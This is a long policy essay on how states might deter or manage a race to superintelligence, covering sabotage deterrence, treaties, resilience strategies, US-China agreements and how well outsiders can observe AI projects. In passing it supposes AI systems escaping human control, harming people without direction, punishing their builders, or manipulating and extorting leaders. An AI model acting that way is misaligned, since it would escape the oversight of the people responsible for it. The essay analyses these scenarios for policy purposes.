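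But being warned of a rule is different from agreeing to it, and the best reply does not rely on agreement at all. A state does not need its neighbour's permission to stop something that could kill its own people. If superintelligence is that dangerous, it makes no difference whether the builder signed anything. This is a good argument, but it is also the MAIM argument, because it justifies force by the danger of the project. The treaty would still improve on MAIM in practice, since many governments would have settled on the limit beforehand. (Whether their approval would make an attack just is a separate matter.)

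How often the problem would arise depends on which countries stay out. If the United States and China both joined, they could deny chips to most other countries, and sanctions might well be enough for the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, so the two powers would have some time to try milder measures. If China or the United States refused to sign, however, the members would be threatening a nuclear power over a limit it had rejected, and the treaty would offer very little that MAIM does not.

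### Two proposals from 2026

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an extension of MAIM, would put most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities under a new international organisation. The organisation could cut off any project that crossed an agreed threshold. To keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical, each member state could also intervene, at first through shared off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone. The proposal argues that ordinary inspection treaties are too easy to cheat, citing the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme of about 40,000 people.

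A state that keeps its chips in shared facilities has little left to cheat with, but it is hard to get states to hand them over. The strategy would have European countries form an early coalition and announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds for intervention, partly to put pressure on governments that had not joined. Until those governments gave in, they would face thresholds they had not accepted and could not know precisely, so the arrangement would be closer to MAIM than to a treaty.

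Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a penalty that a future superintelligence would impose, with no use of force by states. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A system that shared broadly human values would presumably understand treachery, and would know of the agreement from its training data. It might then punish the people who cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. If the system did not care about treachery, its builders could not trust it either, and would have been foolish to build it.

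The proposal requires almost nothing and could strengthen the deterrent effect of any other agreement. It would do little to stop a government that expected its AI simply to obey orders, though Manheim thinks such a system would be disastrous for its creators too. Manheim says the proposal would help marginally and would not ensure safety by itself. Outsiders are again a problem, because a state that openly rejected the agreement has not betrayed anyone. The AI would have to decide whether a widely endorsed rule binds states that never endorsed it.

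### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no limit on training, computing power or AI capability. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

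The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military decision. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if fully enforced, the agreement would govern how armies use AI and leave both countries free to build systems as powerful as they liked.

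Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He had previously argued that regulation would help China win the race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

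In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Greek, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development and proposes an international standards body modelled on those in finance. Britain hopes to conclude an AI safety "pact" when it hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

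## The case for renouncing sabotage and building resilience

A treaty limit on AI needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, but either government could decide on its own to leave its rival's AI projects alone and prepare for whatever they produce. Michael Mazarr recommended roughly this in a 2026 RAND proposal, as did David Frelinger and Karl Mueller in another that year. Under both proposals, the country would respond to a rival's progress by making itself harder to hurt.

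### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls the first plan "Resilient Equilibrium". It assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no country gains control over the rest in a single moment. On this path, Mazarr worries more about separate incidents that grow worse over time: a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with an AI's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a model that causes harm without human direction. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and bombing that power's data centres would do little to prevent them.

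The first of the plan's four elements is the mutual pledge not to preempt the other side's AI progress. Washington could write the pledge into its official doctrine and back it with public assurances and some openness about its military posture. Mazarr thinks there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to be enough. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and American officials have often doubted that promise. But the two countries could build on a pledge, for example by working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each could also show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that others did not come to expect to be subjugated.

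Such a pledge would be hard to verify. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a military cyber command's ordinary work, even when little is at stake. A government could therefore make the pledge while its hackers kept the means to break it.

The plan's second element, better intelligence, adds to this difficulty. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, including which capabilities are advancing fastest and where misuse or loss of control may be starting, and expects this to become more important than intelligence on foreign armed forces. But hackers who get deep enough into a lab's network to watch a training run may also be able to spoil it, and a lab that discovers them can't easily tell whether they came to spy or to sabotage. The pledge would be easier to believe if the two governments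 also agreed what kinds of spying it allowed.

The third element is to keep investing in AI, and in the social preparation needed to use it well, to avoid falling decisively behind. A country that is roughly level with its rival has less reason to panic. But both countries have to feel level, and American officials intend to keep a lead, which may frighten Beijing even if it reassures Washington.

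According to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Mazarr writes, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider applying AI as important as having the best model. Mueller suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering and then making better use of the results. Sabotage would undermine that strategy by wrecking the research China hoped to copy. A Chinese government that thought this way would give up almost nothing by pledging to renounce sabotage, but it would probably go on stealing models.

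Resilience is the fourth element and the centre of the plan. The United States would protect the AI industry by dispersing, concealing, hardening and actively defending facilities, and by keeping spare capacity. For society as a whole, Mazarr's list includes much stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems are down.

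This fourth element is also Mazarr's answer to the way MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines suited to striking first, but in Mazarr's view their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile. Resilient Equilibrium is meant to restore that futility. If a state attacked its rival out of fear of superintelligence, the rival could still hit back in many different ways.

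An unnamed defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, gives a reason to doubt that the inversion is so complete. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A government that lost a data centre would still have its missiles and hackers, so it would feel less pressure to strike first than a government whose nuclear weapons were vulnerable to attack. Mazarr's objection is stronger if the project under attack was about to provide the country's main defence.

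### What has to survive an attack

Frelinger and Mueller take the name of their "AGI Rideout" strategy from nuclear strategy, where a country rides out an attack by absorbing it before responding, instead of launching its own missiles on warning. They trace much of the danger to a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this may race recklessly or attack whoever is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards.

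Renouncing sabotage and building resilience works only if American AI development can survive sabotage and the country can withstand new weapons that a rival builds with AI. A rival has little to gain from attacking American AI work that would carry on after the attack. The United States has less reason to attack a rival's project if it expects to cope with whatever the rival's AI produces, because MAIM's argument for sabotage depends on the fear that no country could cope.

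Mueller's chapter goes into more detail about protecting the AI industry. An attacker could target chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. Each needs a different defence, since physical barriers against missiles do not stop hackers or bribed engineers. Spreading the work over more sites, including some in allied countries, and being able to rebuild quickly would both reduce the damage from any one attack. Unlike a threat of retaliation, these measures do not depend on the rival believing that a future action will be carried out, because they are already in place when it decides whether to attack.

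Resilience measures also have to be paid for in advance, often by duplicating expensive equipment, and one neglected weak point can undo the rest because the attacker will choose it. Mueller adds that protection deters only if attacking is costly. A hacker can try repeatedly for very little money, so even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking. Hardening can therefore limit the damage from cyber sabotage without deterring attempts.

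Some of the protection is already feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that engineers could build with proven technology to protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. The designs divide a facility's systems into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. But these facilities are for running finished models, and MAIM's saboteurs would want to disrupt training at least as much.

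Data diodes also would not protect a data centre from drones. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a target list that named dozens more American-owned facilities. Iran was not trying to hold back an AI project, so companies have reason to protect their data centres whether or not any government adopts MAIM.

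Armed forces would have to survive as well. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that methods used to protect nuclear weapons, such as putting them on submarines and mobile launchers, can also protect conventional missiles. He would give priority to redundant communications and secure control systems even with today's technology.

An anonymous review of Rideout, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says that Frelinger and Mueller propose a new agency to respond to AI threats and a national intelligence centre for AI. The reviewer finds this contradictory because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can recognise when a rival is approaching AGI, but expect them to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The two tasks are not equally hard, though. A rival has to manufacture and test a new kind of drone swarm before using it in combat, while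 a sudden improvement in a model may leave no sign outside the data centre. The reviewer raises a stronger objection by asking what happens if AI improves itself so fast that every countermeasure comes too late. Riding out the transition might then only postpone defeat.

The reviewer also doubts that all this would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. Mueller's chapter concedes that private companies, which own most of the American AI industry, may resist measures that make their work less efficient. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies in effect that resilience can be a competitive advantage. A country's long-run gain from AI is the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles those problems slightly better each year could eventually overtake one that developed the best models first. This argument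 is stronger for governments than for companies, because a company that builds a backup data centre pays for all of it, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney describe, without endorsing, a policy of massive retaliation, hardening and secrecy. This is a tougher variant of resilience. Like Mazarr's plan, it includes hardening, but it has no pledge and offers the rival no reassurance.

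Supporters of renouncing sabotage hope to keep the option of a decisive American victory. By accepting MAIM, the United States would help lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. They also expect some Americans to see any deal made under a Chinese threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail, whatever its merits.

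The threat of retaliation has some precedent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can work without being precise, citing similar warnings by American generals and the fact that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if a vague threat can protect a power grid, it might protect a data centre too. In that case the example also counts against MAIM, because a government could deter sabotage of its AI projects in the same way.

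Mueller's chapter explains why deterring sabotage by threatening punishment might be difficult. Sabotaging the saboteur's own AI projects in return may be too mild, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI programme to destroy the leader's. The punishment would therefore have to reach beyond AI, but the rival may doubt that anyone would carry it out. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable for a large missile attack on American infrastructure, but hardly for a training run that fails for no obvious reason. If nobody can identify the saboteur, there is also no one to punish, though Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage.

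Mueller mentions that a government could make retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilian populations, so that an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. The government would then be using its own citizens to protect its computers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends putting data centres in remote places to make escalation less likely.

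### What hardening signals

Hendrycks and Khoja object that hardening may provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. They advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation", and warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic. A government that fears sabotage might put its best AI systems in the same kind of bunker as one that plans to seize dominance, and rivals who cannot see inside may assume it has the second motive.

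Building a bunker also gives a frightened government a reason to strike early. During construction, a rival can still stop the project with fairly limited force. Once the bunker is finished, the rival may have to choose between accepting the project and going to war. The commenter who defends MAIM applies the same reasoning to the threat of massive retaliation, calling it "effective hardening" because it protects a project without a physical bunker. The commenter considers this policy plausible but destabilising, and can imagine rivals treating it as an act of war.

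The objection fits the tougher variant closely, since its supporters want to keep a bid for dominance open. Mazarr's plan is more vulnerable to it than it first appears, because its protective measures include concealment. If both countries hid their AI facilities, neither would get the intelligence the plan also calls for. The anonymous review of Rideout points out that Beijing could also mistake American hardening for preparation to break out of the race.

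The resilience camp's best answer is that most protective measures give a state little power to attack anyone. According to Mueller's chapter, a state can't make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, but many measures don't force this choice. Spare power supplies, better disaster recovery and the ability to trace a cyberattack hide nothing from a rival, and the rival can adopt them too. A government could start with these and leave the largest training sites open to observation while it negotiates over those sites.

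Some resilience also develops without anyone deciding to build it. Companies built most of the American AI industry to serve customers, and it is already so large and varied that it would be hard to cripple. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make this industry vulnerable enough to reassure China. China would have to believe it could do serious damage, and Washington would have to persuade many private companies to leave themselves exposed.

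Hendrycks and Khoja could accept much of this, since they object to drastic hardening, not to every precaution. Agreeing on a buried or secret training site is harder, because it would protect an honest owner from sabotage but could also hide an intelligence recursion from everyone else. How much a rival should fear such a site depends on what the AI inside it could do.

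## Whether a lead in AI threatens a rival's survival

Whether a lead in AI threatens a rival's survival depends just as much on what the rival's own AI could do. A country whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's can use it to find holes in its own defences and develop similar weapons at about the same time. Delaney therefore rejects the idea that one country could gain supremacy by crossing a finishing line a week before the other.

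The gap in capability matters less if a state loses control of its AI system. But to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader has to get far ahead and then turn its lead into power the rival can't resist before the rival catches up.

### How a few months could become a large gap

Suppose one country is six months ahead when it begins an intelligence recursion, and the recursion makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive for this reason. In those months, the leader's AI might go from roughly human level to far above it.

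The lead in time hasn't grown in this example. If the rival starts its own recursion and runs it equally fast, it will reach the leader's present position in another six months. The leader has to use its advantage within those six months, or use it to stop the rival from following. If research then slows for both countries because the easy discoveries have run out, the gap will shrink without sabotage.

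The rival might also steal the leader's models. According to *Against racing to AGI*, labs cannot prevent states from doing this at current levels of cybersecurity, and very advanced AI may give no decisive advantage over a competitor whose AI is only slightly worse. But the thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale, and has to steal again whenever the leader builds a better one, which could be often during recursive self-improvement.

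A country with better AI must still turn it into better weapons, which takes time. James Fearon, in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would have to build the factories, make thousands of small production decisions and train an army to use the swarms. Mazarr adds that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains.

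Some military changes could nevertheless happen faster than planners can respond. A paper by OpenAI on international security describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, the science would be decades beyond anything expected during their service life. This is a thought experiment, but the difficulty is real, because a navy can't replace its submarines as fast as an AI might find new ways to detect them.

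Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. The first is that superintelligence brings an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see where the leader was heading and interfere. The second is that the leader can undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

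### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country could not have such an advantage while a rival could destroy its cities. It would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which Patell and Guest say would require "a battery of demanding technical conditions" to hold. Their definition comes from a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that these conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI.

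Fearon's chapter explains why disarming a nuclear power would be so hard. The attacker would have to find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also add decoys cheaply. A cyberattack on the defender's communications might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

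Even a perfect missile defence would leave a state other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or release undersea drones near the enemy's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If submarines in the oceans became easy to detect, as some people fear, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal.

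The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because even a small failure would be catastrophic. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two researchers, gives the example of a first strike that is 95% effective. The 5% of Russian or Chinese weapons that survived could still do enormous damage to the United States. In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy calls nuclear deterrence a key check on even the most technologically powerful states.

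Some disagree. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Fearon's countermeasures also take time. Fearon acknowledges this when discussing conventional missiles, saying it would help if the defender had time to build and adjust. A state that is effectively five years behind and has six months to respond may not have time to move its submarines into a lake.

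Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI able to brainwash or extort the leaders who control the weapons. He declines to plan around such powers because anyone free to imagine any capability can imagine a threat that no policy would stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives a government no way to tell which AI project would produce such a system, or how soon.

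On the whole, Fearon's argument about conquest is more convincing. But a rival may also fear losses much less severe than conquest. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if it is no longer a great power, even if the Communist Party still governs. Nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent that. Fearon's own example of a state made safe by nuclear weapons is North Korea, which is hard to invade but has a tiny economy. China's leaders might regard surviving in that condition as a defeat.

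An imagined danger could also cause a war. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely but worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to shoot. If one side got modestly better at finding submarines, that fear could get worse, and the other side would feel pressure to make expensive and perhaps dangerous changes to its nuclear forces.

### Why a promise may not be enough

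If a lead in AI could give one state such power, that state could promise not to abuse it, but its rivals could not be sure it would keep the promise once it was ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. A rising state can offer its rival good terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand terms more favorable to itself, and no court can hold it to the old ones. The declining state may therefore choose war now over the poor settlement it expects later, even if neither side has misread the other's strength or intentions.

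If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep making small concessions that its rival prefers to war. If the shift is large and sudden, the rising state may have nothing to offer now that would make up for what its rival stands to lose later. Mazarr's gradual path to superintelligence would therefore ease the commitment problem, while an intelligence recursion would be close to the worst case.

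Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could avoid this problem by committing not to dominate its rival. In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and its rival must choose between attacking first and trusting it. The stronger state's promise is believable only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation probably wouldn't be enough, since a country that dominated the world would care less what others thought of it.

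Paying a large sum up front would not prove good faith either. An aggressive state would pay it as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. Intentions can also change, since the officials who made the promise may leave office or find that they like the power once they have it.

Some stronger measures would put the leader's property at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Patell and Guest consider such an arrangement very unlikely today, and an AI-equipped aggressor might take the chips back.

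They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether Washington would use it to threaten the rival's existence. Such a rival needs less reassurance, and the reassurance need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

### When sabotage would pay

These doubts can go into a simple test. Let q be a state's present share of the power that it and its rival divide between them, and q′ the share it would keep if the rival made a breakthrough. Let π be the chance of that breakthrough and s the chance that sabotage would prevent it. A state that waits expects to lose π × (q − q′), and sabotage would save it a fraction s of that loss. Sabotage therefore pays if

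s × π × (q − q′) > cost of sabotage

with the cost expressed as a share of everything at stake.

Suppose, for illustration, that the state has half the power now (q = 0.5) and would have a tenth after a breakthrough by its rival (q′ = 0.1), and that sabotage has an even chance of working (s = 0.5). If the chance of a breakthrough is 0.3, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the state's losses from carrying it out are less than 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 of the total stake. If the chance is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.18.

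The main drawback of sabotage would presumably be the risk of war. Suppose a war would leave the saboteur with nothing, and sabotage had no other drawback. In the first case, the state can expect a share of 0.38 if it waits and 0.44 if it sabotages the project without starting a war, so it would accept up to about a 14% chance of war. In the second case, those shares are 0.14 and 0.32, so it would accept up to about 56%. The chance of a breakthrough is three times as high in the second case, but the acceptable risk is roughly four times as high, because a state that already expects to lose nearly everything has less to lose in a war.

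The size of the gap can matter as much as the chance of a breakthrough. If theft or its own research would leave the state with a share of 0.4, the limit is only 0.045 even when a breakthrough is 90% likely. That is lower than in the first case, where the breakthrough was much less likely but the gap was large. Doubt about the rival's intentions also lowers the limit, so a state that sees only an even chance that the rival would exploit its lead should halve all these figures. But if the state expects the rival to lose control of the system, q′ is zero however close the race is.

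The test treats a delay as a complete success, so it overstates the value of sabotage wherever the rival could rebuild. It also works only if governments can put numbers on events that have never happened. Even so, it shows why two reasonable officials with the same view of war and of their rival's character might disagree about bombing a data centre, solely because they differ about how much of their country's power would survive a breakthrough.

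### How fast AI is improving and how far behind China is

The chance of a breakthrough looks higher at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before later training shapes its behaviour. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

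That does not mean AI became useful seven times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries that the way OpenAI measured the curve might have produced its shape, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

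Other measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined in April. In a later investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

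OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Ramez Naam is more skeptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI handling much shorter tasks in everyday work than well-known forecasts implied. He finds that this gap is growing. Recursive self-improvement would require AI to succeed at that messier work as well as at tests.

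China remains fairly close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) compares the benchmark scores of models that anyone can download with those of the best models that companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that downloadable models were also three months behind on average.

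The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and train for. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too, so comparing published models cannot establish the size of the gap. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

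A three-month lag also matters more when AI is improving faster. If the pace has doubled, three months now brings as much progress as six months did before, so China could stay three months behind and still fall further behind in capability. For now the gap looks too small to support a fear of imminent domination, particularly between states with nuclear weapons. Acceleration makes a large gap easier to imagine, but one will only appear if the leader speeds up and its rival can't follow.

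### How Washington and Beijing see the stakes

American leaders often talk as if the lead in AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Katzke and Futerman observed that year that the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. A government can want that advantage without believing that a single AI system will be decisive.

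Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr says that Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They also expect China's freely available models to win it influence abroad despite being less powerful. Mazarr thinks this could change if one clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence and forced either country to consider the possibility of strategic defeat.

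Chinese analysts watch American companies closely. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. Even if an American president sincerely said that a private lab's project had nothing to do with the armed forces, Beijing might not believe it. Chinese strategists also value what they call "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A project that seemed likely to end that vulnerability would therefore threaten this stability.

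American rhetoric could make the threat more believable. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anyone in Beijing who took this literally would have a reason to stop the American project. American officials would give China the same reason if they justified a race by saying that the winner will dominate.

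Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, that is a reason not to race for it. Rivals who understood this would attack before it arrived, unless the leader could hide its project or the rivals thought they could still win. Its builders would also be most likely to lose control of it during the sudden leap in capability that would make it decisive. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did and races only because it expects the other to race.

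That conclusion depends on whether each government fears its rival's lead more than a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing, using the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the risk of catastrophe. In some versions, both states fear a rival's head start more than catastrophe, so they race even though they expect it to end badly. In others, both prefer a joint pause but worry that the rival will cheat. A government that cares greatly about catastrophe and little about losing its lead will find a pause much easier to accept.

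Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why neither country may attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, though that government's intelligence services would first have to recognise it.

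## Whether outsiders can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one

A government watching a rival's AI industry can mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one (a false positive) or overlook a dangerous one (a false negative). Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence and trigger sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would get superintelligence first.

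MAIM works only if states can reliably tell dangerous AI projects from harmless ones. If a state often sabotages harmless projects, its rival gains no safety by holding back. If it often misses dangerous ones, the rival has a fair chance of getting away with a bid for dominance.

### What a rival can see

Outsiders could look for several signs of a dangerous project:

| Sign | How well a rival can see it | When it appears | Main weakness |
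|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Very well, if the company publishes them | Years ahead | Many leading labs share the same aim, and a secretive lab can lie |
| Size of the site | Well, by satellite | During construction | The same building could serve ordinary customers |
| Computing power | Fairly well, from chip sales and electricity use | Before and during training | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
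| Measured capability | Well for released models, badly for internal ones | During and after training | A lab may keep its best models to itself for months |
| Autonomous research | Badly, without spies or inspectors in the lab | When the danger has already begun | It grows gradually out of ordinary assistance |

Stated aims are a poor guide to which projects are dangerous because they would flag too many. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company also says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) asks readers not to take its progress reports as a sign that it intends to try. An analyst in Beijing could use these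 statements to support almost any conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a trigger based on stated aims would already cover much of the American industry. Chinese labs, Arnold says, tend to describe their ambitions in terms of national AI leadership by 2030, and the same trigger might spare them only because they are less explicit.

Large sites are easier to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres without much difficulty, though Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state might hide one underground or spread its training over several sites. Satellite images also don't show whether the computers in a building are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

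Computing power is a better clue to a project's capability. The MAIM paper reports a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to make a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Arnold objects that better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Both claims can be true, because computation predicts performance well across models of very different sizes, but the leading labs all have many chips, and much of the difference between them may come from ideas that outsiders can't measure.

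Testing a model directly would be better still, but outsiders can test only what a company releases. By October 2026 Anthropic had trained three stronger models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The internal models rule out that conclusion. Testing is also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

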